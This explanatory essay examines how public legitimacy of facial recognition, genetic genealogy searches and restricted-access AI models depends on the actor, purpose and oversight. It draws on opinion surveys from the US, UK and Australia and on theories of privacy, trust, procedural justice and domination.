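# How Public Legitimacy of AI Capabilities Depends on Who Wields Them

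## What legitimacy means and why the user matters

People judge a powerful technology partly by who uses it. In June 2019 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 4,272 American adults whether they trusted various groups to use facial recognition (software that identifies people from images of their faces) responsibly. When only the named user changed, 56% trusted law enforcement agencies, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. DNA databases raise the same issue, and more recently AI systems that can find security flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon have raised it too. In each case a society has to decide which organisations may hold the capability, what they may do with it and who oversees them.

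### Legitimacy, trust, acceptance and legality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes between descriptive and normative meanings of "legitimacy." The descriptive meaning comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it believe that it is. Weber traced that belief to tradition, faith in a leader, or confidence that the regime follows rational legal rules. The equivalent for technology is perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that an actor has the right to hold or use a power. Surveys try to measure this belief.

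An actor has normative legitimacy if it in fact has that right, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what confers it. John Locke looked mainly to the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz proposed a test of service, on which an authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. An opinion poll has some bearing on Locke's test, since it collects something a little like consent, but almost none on Raz's, which depends on how well the authority performs. Both philosophers had states in mind. States claim a right to command and an advertiser with a camera does not, so a company's legitimacy has to mean a right to hold or use a power, which is weaker than a right to rule.

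The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's account. He argued that a power relationship is legitimate because it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. On this view, legitimacy depends on whether power meets people's standards for rightful power. This matters for survey work because someone may tell a pollster that police cameras are fine out of habit, or because the subject has never come up. Asking which conditions would make the cameras acceptable gets closer to the standards Beetham had in mind.

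Surveys rarely ask about legitimacy by name. They ask about trust or acceptance, and commentators then treat these as the same thing. Trust is an expectation about conduct, for example that the police will use facial recognition carefully and honestly. A person can trust a technology company to keep a database of faces secure and still think that a private firm should not own one. Acceptance is a respondent's answer that a particular use is acceptable or that they support it. It is evidence of perceived legitimacy, but fairly weak evidence if the question was short. Legality is whether the law permits the use.

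In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that studies of new technologies define acceptance, support and acceptability in different ways, and differ over whether the terms should cover behaviour as well as opinion. They also warn that supporting a use of AI does not show that a person would use it, and that opposition is a poor guide to how people will act politically.

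British police use of facial recognition is a case where public acceptance, legality and normative legitimacy differ. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reported in 2026 that in a 2025 Home Office study, 64% of the public supported this use and 11% opposed it. In 2020, however, the Court of Appeal found in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots, and there is still no Act of Parliament specifically about the technology. The 64% figure came five years after that ruling, once the police had new national guidance, so it does not show that the public supported the unlawful pilots.

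Whether the police ought to have the power is a separate question from whether the public approves. Tests in 2025 found that a widely used police search algorithm produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces, and POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A majority can approve of a tool whose errors affect minorities more, but that approval does not justify the errors to the people affected.

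### Actor, purpose and oversight

The gap between Pew's percentages for advertisers and law enforcement could come from the user, the use or both. A respondent who hears "advertisers" probably pictures targeted adverts, and one who hears "law enforcement" pictures the search for a criminal. It therefore helps to separate three variables. The actor is the person or organisation that uses the capability, the purpose is what the actor uses it for, and oversight is the set of rules and outside checks on the actor, such as warrants, audits, regulators and courts.

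Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by, shows how each can vary while the technology stays the same. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, a short guide from the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains the basics. Software finds each face in the video, measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline, and compares the result with a watchlist, a list of people the police are looking for. Each comparison gets a similarity score from 0 to 1, and some British police systems disregard any score below 0.6. A higher score alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the face data at once.

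Nothing about how live facial recognition works limits it to the police, so the actor using it can change. British forces mostly buy their software from private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. The Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command, which is not a police force, plans to expand its own use of live facial recognition at ports, and a supermarket could point the same kind of camera at its entrance.

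Police can use facial recognition for a new purpose just by changing the watchlist. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government factsheet, describes deployments that located a man wanted for two rapes, a missing 14-year-old girl and four people who had failed to appear in court. Someone might welcome the searches for the man and the girl but feel uneasy about the search for people who missed court.

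After the Bridges ruling, police kept using live facial recognition for the same purpose, but under tighter rules. The College of Policing issued national guidance on when forces may use it and whom they may look for, and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for bias. Even so, the government calls present oversight "fragmented", with five public bodies and the courts sharing it.

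Retrospective facial recognition uses similar matching after an event. Police take an image from CCTV, a phone or a video doorbell and search it against stored pictures of known people. In Britain these pictures are in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar faces, a trained operator checks them, and an investigator treats any match as a lead. Police forces run over 25,000 of these searches a month. Live systems scan everyone who walks past, whereas a retrospective search starts from one image of one person. People may well judge the two differently even when the same police force uses both.

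With investigative genetic genealogy, a capability gained a new user and a new purpose at the same time. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One* explains that an ordinary police DNA search compares 16 to 27 markers from a crime-scene sample with a national database, made up mostly of profiles from convicted offenders and people under arrest. Genetic genealogy reads about 600,000 to 1 million markers, enough to identify distant relatives, and searches databases that members of the public contributed to while researching their family trees.

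*Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy*, a 2026 review, describes the later steps. The search returns a ranked list of possible relatives of the unknown person. Genealogists then use census records, obituaries and similar documents to find the ancestors those relatives share, and trace the family tree down to descendants of the right age, sex and location. This produces a hypothesis about who left the DNA, which the police still have to confirm independently, usually with a conventional DNA test.

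Police use of genetic genealogy became famous in April 2018, when California police arrested Joseph James DeAngelo, a suspect in the Golden State Killer's 12 murders and at least 45 rapes. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to websites that match users to their relatives. Hobbyists had been using the same matching function for years without much controversy. As *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* points out, people who join such sites to learn about themselves can become informants on their families.

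### How researchers separate the three

Opinion studies differ in whom they ask and what they ask them to compare. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, for example through a random draw of home addresses, so researchers can calculate how far chance alone might have shifted the result. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an even split of opinion, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. For a sample as large as Pew's, the formula gives about 1.5 points. Adjusting the sample to match the population widens this somewhat, but chance still cannot explain a 20-point gap between police and technology companies.

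An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a small payment. It is much cheaper than a probability sample. Researchers can set quotas or apply weights so that the panel matches the population on age, sex or education, but they cannot correct for differences they never measured, such as the temperament that leads someone to join a panel. Pew has found that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean positive, which can inflate estimates of support. Among 112 AI opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% recruited people online and did neither.

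Neither kind of sample can show why people prefer one user to another. To find out, researchers run experiments inside the survey, which they can do with either kind of sample. In a vignette experiment, respondents read short scenarios that differ at random in one or more details. Half might read that the police are scanning faces on a shopping street to find a violent offender, while the other half read the same text with a security company in place of the police. Because respondents are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so the difference in their average answers measures the effect of the actor. However, readers fill in whatever the text leaves out. If the scenario does not mention oversight, many will assume that the police answer to somebody and that the company does not, so part of the apparent effect of the actor will be an effect of oversight.

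In a choice experiment, people pick between whole packages of features. One package might be use by police, for murder cases only, with a judge's warrant, and the other use by a private company, for any crime, with a yearly audit. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature mattered. They often report relative attribute importance, which is one feature's share of the total swing in choices. Suppose that going from the least to the most popular actor shifts choices by 10 points, and that doing the same for purpose and for oversight shifts them by 20 points each. Oversight's importance is then 20 out of 50, or 40%. That figure depends on the options offered. If the researchers had left out the warrant, the swing due to oversight would probably have been smaller and its importance lower, even though people's opinions were the same.

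### From cameras and DNA to AI

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could cause serious harm if misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Another dangerous capability is finding previously unknown flaws in critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* relies on this ability in Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which it gives selected organisations early access.

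Tiered access means giving users different levels of a capability according to who they are, what they will do with it and what checks they accept. A vetted user is one whose identity and purpose the provider has checked before granting access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three levels. Anyone may use the weakest systems anonymously, users of the middle tier must register, and the strongest systems go only to vetted organisations, which accept full logging and contractual duties. Companies already use similar schemes. OpenAI, for example, lets individuals apply for one level of its cybersecurity programme and keeps the level above for approved organisations.

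Facial recognition and DNA searches are older examples of powerful capabilities that only some people can use, and the public has known about them for longer. By 2019, 86% of Americans had heard at least something about facial recognition. Opinion research on AI is newer. Dreksler and colleagues describe a database in which over half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023, and they urge AI researchers to borrow from longer-established work on other technologies and risks. Almost any respondent can picture a police officer with a camera, but few will have encountered a programme that releases an AI model to approved security teams, so their answers about one are likely to depend on what they already think of companies, governments and the police.

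The comparison has weak points. A facial recognition van stands in one street with a sign on its side, and a police database has a custodian. An AI model is a file of numbers (its "weights") that anyone who obtains it can copy. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that this has already been done to thousands of text models. At the start of 2026, the best published models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Restricting a capability to approved users may therefore provide only a limited period of exclusivity, and research on police cameras offers little evidence about whether people would value such a restriction.

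A user's distance from the people affected also matters. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but those customers may be anywhere in the world, and the people they might harm will not see them at work. In this respect, genetic genealogy is a closer parallel than the camera van, since the California investigators uploaded a profile to a website.

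The last difference is purpose. Before a camera is deployed, a watchlist determines whom it will look for, but a general-purpose model's use is not fixed in advance. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security work to its broader coding ability, so the same model can find a flaw for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it, and can also write an accounting program. Because the use can change with every request, a provider that has vetted a customer still has to monitor what the customer asks for.

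## Theories of why the same capability is judged differently in different hands

In Pew's survey, three times as many people trusted law enforcement with facial recognition as trusted advertisers with it. One possible reason is that pictures of faces seem to belong with the police but not with an advertiser. Another is that people know little about the software and judge it by what they think of whoever runs it. They may also expect the police to follow fair procedures, or to answer to a court if they do not.

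Scholars have developed each of these ideas into a theory. The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Tom Tyler wanted to explain what people think, while the philosophers Helen Nissenbaum and Philip Pettit were concerned mainly with what people have good reason to object to. A survey can test the philosophers' theories only if we assume that ordinary people respond to the same reasons.

### Information that leaves its setting

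Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) used the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. It builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that each sphere of social life has its own rules about who should get what.

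In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum distinguishes privacy from secrecy. A taxpayer who reports earnings to the tax authority loses no privacy, because the information goes where people expect, but a priest who repeats a confession violates privacy. Many of the norms about where information should go are unwritten, and people may notice them only when somebody breaks one.

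Nissenbaum argues that judging whether a flow of information fits the norms requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the subject (the person the information is about), the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or a judge's warrant. Her example is a video camera in a public place. People in the street can normally look back at whoever is looking at them, and the camera takes that away. The transmission principle has therefore changed even if nothing else has, although the camera's owner may say that passers-by were visible anyway.

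The table applies the five parameters to a DNA profile on a genealogy site, first when another hobbyist searches the site and then when the police do.

| Parameter | A hobbyist looks for cousins | Police look for a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The site, as a family-history service | The site, as a source for a criminal investigation |
| Subject | The customer and, indirectly, the customer's relatives | The same people, one of whom may become a suspect without ever having used the site |
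| Recipient | Another customer | Investigators and the genealogists who work for them |
| Type of information | A probable family relationship | A lead to the identity of an unknown person |
| Transmission principle | Mutual exchange, in which each customer can find and be found | Whatever the site's terms allow the police, with nothing given in return |

The terms on which information is shared matter, as well as who receives it. *Genetic Privacy After Carpenter* (Ram, 2019) compares how far customers of different DNA sites had consented to police searches. The recipient was the same in every case, and the information was broadly the same. Ram judged consent likely, at least in part, at GEDmatch and questionable at FamilyTreeDNA, while the privacy practices of 23andMe and Ancestry reinforced their customers' expectation of privacy.

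Consent is a difficult condition to apply to DNA because a customer's profile also exposes relatives. *A Social Privacy Approach to Investigative Genetic Genealogy* (De Groot, 2024) begins with a search that, according to the prosecution, the FBI made in a public genealogy database after four University of Idaho students were murdered in 2022. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a database covering about 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of almost everyone in that population. If that is right, a small minority can in effect consent on behalf of almost everyone else. Opinion surveys that ask people only about their own DNA do not cover this problem.

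For Nissenbaum, a broken norm creates only a presumption against the new practice, which she then weighs by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and by the purposes of the setting. She illustrates the last with medicine, where patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's. One could argue similarly that if police searches drove customers off genealogy sites, family research would suffer, although so would the search for murderers.

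The five parameters do not include purpose. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Without one, police searches for a murderer and for a burglar can look the same.

If contextual integrity describes how people think, surveys should find that acceptance depends on combinations of parameters, such as the actor and the type of information, rather than on a fixed ranking of actors. For example, people should accept a hospital's use of medical records more readily than its use of footage from a shopping street. Answers should also vary more when a question omits a parameter, because respondents will fill the gap in different ways. And a person's general concern for privacy should be a poor predictor of their view of a particular case, as Martin and Shilton (2016)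 found in an experiment on phone apps reported in *Putting mobile application privacy in context*.

The main objection to contextual integrity is that it can be made to fit almost any answer. An analyst has to compare a new technology with a familiar setting, and several settings may fit. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis, a law professor, recalls that scholars compared search engines with public libraries. A genealogy site could be like a family archive, where a detective is an intruder, or like a public noticeboard, where a detective may read what everyone else reads. Diamantis cites earlier critics who doubted that careful analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. He expects the ambiguity to favour companies in court because they can afford better lawyers. Nissenbaum concedes that a norm she treats as a "settled accommodation" of interests might only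 reflect what powerful people prefer.

Survey researchers therefore have to write down which norm they think applies before they see the answers. Contextual integrity is also limited to personal information. It suits cameras and DNA databases, but it applies only by analogy to an AI model that finds flaws in software, because such a model need not pass on information about anyone.

### Judging the operator instead of the technology

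Few people can assess the error rate of a face-matching algorithm or the safety of a genetically modified crop. Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in *Social Trust* (1995) that people cope with such complexity by trusting someone else to handle it, and that they choose whom to trust largely by whether the person or organisation seems to share their values. They can do this without checking track records, which they may also be unable to assess.

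Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that trust in the institutions that use gene technology makes people see more benefit and less risk in it, and that these perceptions determine whether they accept it. In this model, trust affects acceptance only through these perceptions.

Suppose a one-unit rise in trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5 units and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. Suppose also that each unit of perceived benefit raises acceptance by 0.6 and each unit of perceived risk lowers it by 0.3. The one-unit rise in trust then raises acceptance by (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 units. Siegrist used structural equation modelling, which fits several linked equations at once, to estimate the real figures from a survey of 1,001 Swiss citizens. The model fitted the data well.

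A good fit does not show which way the causes run, though, since a model with some of the arrows reversed can often reproduce the same correlations. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, suggested that people start with a general attitude for or against a technology, which shapes both how risky they think it is and how far they trust those in charge. On this account, someone who dislikes modified food will distrust its regulator whatever the regulator does.

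Later work on genetically modified food lends some support to the view that trust is a consequence of acceptance rather than a cause of it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts on three sets of British data and favoured this one. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, found that trust in a source did not seem to change how people responded to its information, but their existing attitude to the food affected what they thought of the source's motives.

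*Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries* (Siegrist, 2001) reanalysed a survey of 17 European countries. Across countries, wanting society to encourage modified food had a rank correlation of 0.91 with finding it useful and 0.97 with finding it morally acceptable. Siegrist took such figures to mean that the questions measured a single underlying attitude. If so, perceived benefit cannot explain much of acceptance, because the two are nearly the same thing. Support for modified food was also lower in richer countries, where newspapers ran more stories that mentioned only risks. Something other than trust in the operator probably contributed to this difference.

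Even so, a general attitude to facial recognition cannot fully explain Pew's results, because the same respondents gave very different answers for police, technology companies and advertisers. Such an attitude can explain why some respondents trust every user more than other respondents do, but not why nearly everyone's trust drops when the user is an advertiser.

The claim that trust is a substitute for knowledge has weaker support. In 2000 Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities was linked to lower perceived risk only where the students felt they knew little. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, including nuclear power, handguns and police actions. Trust was again linked to lower perceived risk, but slightly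 more strongly among people who felt well informed. Both effects were small. For each standard deviation increase in trust, perceived risk was 0.18 standard deviations lower when knowledge was high and 0.15 lower when it was low.

Pauer and colleagues then looked for another explanation and found that trust mattered slightly more among people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirming, but it would make sense for cameras, since a passer-by who understands facial recognition still cannot switch it off. Dread and unfamiliarity also raise perceived risk, whoever the operator is. Siegrist has become more cautious too, concluding in a 2021 review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, and that most studies are surveys, which provide limited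 information about causes.

If the trust shortcut theory is right, the gap in approval between two actors should shrink when a survey compares respondents who see equal risk and equal benefit. The ranking of actors should also carry over from one technology to the next. For example, people who trust the police with cameras should also trust them with DNA, even though the settings differ. Contextual integrity would instead lead one to expect the ranking to change with the setting.

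### Fair process

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reported telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts, whether they thought these institutions deserved obedience, and how often they broke minor laws. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. How legitimate people considered the authorities depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether the outcome favored them.

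Tyler calls this procedural justice. In his account, people look for a chance to tell their side (often called "voice"), a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, signs of good motives, and some way to correct a mistake. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that having a say made a procedure seem fairer even when it could not change the decision. They set students work targets and let some comment before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. Tyler and Lind's explanation is that people take being heard as a sign that the authority regards them as full members of the community.

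Tyler's account implies that, for a dangerous or intrusive capability, how an actor got and uses its power can matter as much as the results. Someone whom police stop after a false facial recognition match may still think the police are entitled to use the system if the officer explains the stop and apologises, and if there is somewhere to complain. Consultation, published rules and a route of appeal should therefore raise acceptance even among people who dislike the decision itself. Surveys can test this only if they ask about unpopular uses.

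Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep pointed out in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that most of the evidence is correlational, much the same problem that affects research on trust. People who already respect the police may be more likely to describe an encounter with them as fair. Another difficulty is that Tyler's respondents had often met the officials they were judging, whereas almost nobody will meet the person who decides which companies may use a restricted AI model. The public can judge that process only from a description, which may have much less effect than experiencing a fair procedure.

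### Power without a check

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the capacity to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, even if the interference never happens. He calls this condition domination. He uses the old puzzle of a slave whose master is kind and may never give an order the slave resents. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be free, which Pettit thinks is absurd. The "republican" tradition he revives is unrelated to the US party and goes back to Roman ideas about the difference between a citizen and a slave.

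For Pettit, interference is not arbitrary if something forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A tax that a legislature has debated and courts can review interferes with people without dominating them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that power dominates people when they have no share in controlling it. The argument applies to companies as well as states, and in both cases people are still dominated even if those in power have good character. A chief constable who uses cameras only to look for rapists, but could use them to look for anyone, still dominates the public, as a kind master still dominates his slaves.

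The genealogy site GEDmatch illustrates the difference between a promise and a check. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the site limited police searches to homicides, sexual assaults and unidentified bodies after the Golden State Killer arrest in 2018. One of its founders then made an exception for a Utah detective investigating an attempted murder. Many people would approve of that search, but Pettit would object that customers had depended on the founder's goodwill all along, and would have done so even if he had refused the detective.

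Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, in essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), reply that what matters is how probable interference is. By that measure, a slave loses little freedom if a kind master is very unlikely to interfere, and most real masters are objectionable because the risk is high. Survey researchers could use this disagreement to ask whether a legal check still raises acceptance among respondents who think the police are very unlikely to misuse a camera system. It should if people think as Pettit does, but it should add very little if they think like Carter and Kramer, as the trust shortcut also implies.

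Pettit's theory suggests two more predictions. Respondents should give more credit to a rule that an outside body can enforce than to an identical rule the actor wrote for itself. Oversight should also matter more for powerful actors than for weak ones, regardless of how much people like them. Neither prediction follows from the philosophy alone, because Pettit was arguing about what freedom is, not what the public thinks.

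### Findings that would separate the theories

If a survey finds that a judge's warrant makes police searches more acceptable, the result does not favour any of these theories, because each can explain it. For Nissenbaum, a warrant is the customary transmission principle for police searches. For Siegrist, it could lower perceived risk. Tyler would point to the neutral decision-maker, and Pettit would say that the police can no longer act as they please. Researchers learn more by varying the actor and the safeguard together.

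Suppose 60% of people accept a police camera system without outside oversight and 70% accept it with oversight, while the figures for a private company's system are 20% and 45%. Oversight adds 10 points for the police and 25 for the company. The 15-point difference between these gains is called an interaction, and the theories make different predictions about it. If oversight substitutes for missing trust, it should help a distrusted company more than a trusted police force, as in this example, provided people trust the overseer. If people object to unchecked power itself, oversight should also substantially increase acceptance of the police system, perhaps more than the company's, since police can arrest people.

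Tyler's followers would add actors about whom people know nothing, a group that surveys rarely separate out. Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind found in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (1998) that a chance to voice an opinion mattered most to participants who had no information about whether the authority was trustworthy. It mattered less to those who knew whether they could trust the authority, even when they knew they could not. Oversight might therefore do more for the legitimacy of an unfamiliar AI company than for that of a trusted hospital or a distrusted data broker.

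On Nissenbaum's theory, how much a safeguard helps depends on whether it suits the setting. A warrant should make police use more acceptable, and patient consent should do the same for a hospital. Neither may do much for an advertiser who wants DNA profiles, because an advertiser is the wrong recipient for them. The strongest evidence for her theory would be a change in how the public ranks the same actors between settings, such as accepting hospitals more than police for genetic data but police more than hospitals for street cameras. General trust in each actor could not by itself produce that reversal.

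Interactions are hard to measure. A survey might randomly divide 2,000 respondents into four groups of 500, one for each combination of two actors with and without oversight. If opinion is near an even split, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way for the overall effect of oversight and about 8.8 points for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin of error would take four times as many respondents. The 15-point gap in the example would show up clearly, but a 5-point gap would not.

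Percentages also have a ceiling. If 90% of people already accept a hospital's use of a technology, oversight can add at most 10 points, whereas it could add 50 for an actor that starts at 40%. The distrusted actor may therefore gain more only because its acceptance had more room to rise. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a longer rating scale, or by studying uses that are contentious even for a trusted actor, such as police searches of DNA databases for minor offences.

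## Surveys on facial recognition and DNA databases

Surveys on facial recognition and DNA databases cover enough countries, users of the technologies and ways of asking to show which actors people prefer and how stable that preference is. Most opinion surveys are designed to measure public approval, often because a government or campaign group has a decision to make, rather than to test theories about trust or privacy.

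### The 2019 baseline

In the June 2019 survey that covered trust, the Pew Research Center also asked whether particular uses of facial recognition were acceptable. Among Americans, 59% accepted its use by police to assess security threats in public spaces, and 15% rejected it. Opinion was almost evenly split on landlords tracking who enters and leaves an apartment building (36% accepted this and 34% rejected it). More people rejected than accepted its use by employers to record attendance (41% to 30%) and by advertisers to see how people react to public displays (54% to 15%). The rest were unsure or had not heard of the technology. Police ranked first on both acceptability and trust, though only 17% of Americans trusted them "a great deal" to use facial recognition responsibly.

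A month later the polling company YouGov put similar questions to 4,109 people aged 16 and over in the UK. *Beyond face value* (2019) presents the results for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Respondents ticked the purposes for which they would permit facial recognition. Police use in criminal investigations was permitted by 70%, although a chart elsewhere in the report shows 63%. Smaller shares would permit it for unlocking their own phones (54%), replacing passports at airports (50%) and day-to-day policing (49%). Only 7% would let supermarkets use it to track shoppers, and 4% would let employers use it to judge the mood and personality of job candidates.

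YouGov told respondents to assume that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for every use, yet only 7% approved of use by supermarkets. As Nissenbaum's theory would predict, a promise of safeguards does not seem to make a use acceptable to people who think it is wrong. But respondents may not have believed the promise. Of the 77% who were uncomfortable with shops tracking customers, 70% said they did not trust companies to use the technology ethically. The tick-box format also lowers the figures somewhat, because people may leave a box unticked out of indecision or haste rather than disapproval.

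British support for police use of facial recognition was conditional. In total, 71% agreed that the police should be able to use it in public spaces if it helps reduce crime, and 65% rejected an outright ban, but 55% wanted the government to restrict police use to specific circumstances. Many also approve without knowing what rules exist. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* describes significant gaps in public awareness of how little regulation there is. Someone who supports police use while assuming that a strict law governs it has not endorsed the current arrangements.

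### Britain, Australia and the United States

Pew and the Ada Lovelace Institute used different questions, so their results cannot show whether Americans and Britons differ. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that gave the same questionnaire to 3,124 people in the UK, Australia and the US between December 2019 and January 2020. People answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, and the researchers counted answers of 4, 5 or 6 as trust or agreement. The table gives the percentages who trusted each user with facial recognition, and the percentages who agreed with each user tracking citizens.

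| | UK | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the police to use it responsibly | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| Trust the government to use it responsibly | 42% | 44% | 43% |
| Trust private companies to use it responsibly | 13% | 12% | 27% |
| Agree with the police using it to track citizens | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Agree with private companies using it to track citizens | 13% | 10% | 28% |

Respondents in all three countries trusted the police most, the government second and companies least. Americans trusted the police less than the others did and trusted companies about twice as much, so the gap in trust between police and companies was 26 points in the US and about 50 in the UK. Yet Americans were the most willing to let the police track citizens, the opposite of what we would expect if trust in the operator drove differences in acceptance between countries. Americans may be more relaxed about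 tracking, whoever does it.

Some of the difference between countries could come from how the researchers recruited people. They found Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and Britons through both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar site for research studies. The American sample was 57% male, while the other two were mostly female. However, 53% of the Americans trusted the police with facial recognition, close to the 56% in Pew's random-sample survey six months earlier. This is the only question that allows such a comparison.

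Dislike of commercial use extends beyond English-speaking countries. Ritchie and colleagues cite a Beijing News Think Tank survey in which over 80% of Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition in Beijing's commercial zones.

### The Home Office survey

The most detailed evidence on a single user, the police, is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which covers England and Wales. The ministry's contractor used a panel recruited from randomly drawn home addresses. It invited 9,676 members in January 2025, and 3,920 gave usable answers, a response rate of 40%. It invited extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, whose police force has led in using the technology, and weighted the answers to correct for this. The weighting reduces the precision of the results to about that of a simple random sample of 2,706, with a margin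 of error of roughly 1.9 points either way.

That margin covers only chance, and people who distrust the authorities may be less willing to finish a questionnaire about the police.

Most of the 64% who supported police use did so mildly, and only 14% of respondents supported it strongly. Another 11% opposed it, and about a quarter took neither side. Just 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use before the survey, so many people must have formed a view as they read the question. Independent British research has produced similar results, according to POST. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the Home Office cited the survey, alongside a public consultation, as evidence for new law and said it would introduce a statutory framework and an independent oversight body.

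Support varied widely with trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted the police completely, 72% among those who trusted them somewhat, 46% among those who did not trust them very much and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. The two extreme groups had only about 300 people each, but a gap of 51 points is far too large to be due to chance. As with gene technology, though, a survey that questions people only once cannot show whether trust produces support or a general outlook produces both.

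Even among people with no trust at all in the police, only 39% opposed facial recognition, while 30% supported it and the rest were undecided. Some people in this group may see a machine as a check on officers they distrust, although the published results do not show whether this is so.

Respondents could also tick concerns from a list. The most common, at 68%, was that someone might misuse or hack the technology. The risk of false identification worried 49%, but only 19% ticked unreliability or inaccuracy and 20% ticked bias. People apparently worry more about an innocent person being stopped than about accuracy in the abstract, so the 19% figure alone would understate their concern about errors. The survey also predates the news of bias in the police search algorithm, which the Home Office identified only in December 2025, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible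 police use* (2026) notes. The public accepts retrospective searches, which rely on that algorithm, more readily than any other use.

### What "at least sometimes acceptable" measures

The Home Office described four uses and asked how acceptable each one was. According to its summary, 97% found retrospective searches acceptable. The lowest figure was 84%, for officers photographing someone in the street and checking their identity on a mobile phone. Both figures combine the answers "always", "usually" and "sometimes", so they include people who found the use acceptable only sometimes.

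| Police use | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Unsure | At least sometimes | Always or usually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% | 97% | 81% |
| Live cameras to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 65% |
| Live cameras to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% | 88% | 59% |
| Mobile identity check by an officer | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 5% | 84% | 50% |

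(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Three of the four definite answers count as acceptance, including "sometimes", which covers a wide range of views. A person who thinks the police should scan crowds only during a hunt for a terrorist would have to answer "sometimes", and so would someone who objects to the cameras only outside schools, though the two would vote for very different laws. The combined figure therefore measures how many people can imagine at least one case in which the use would be right, and few people would deny that such a case exists for any police power.

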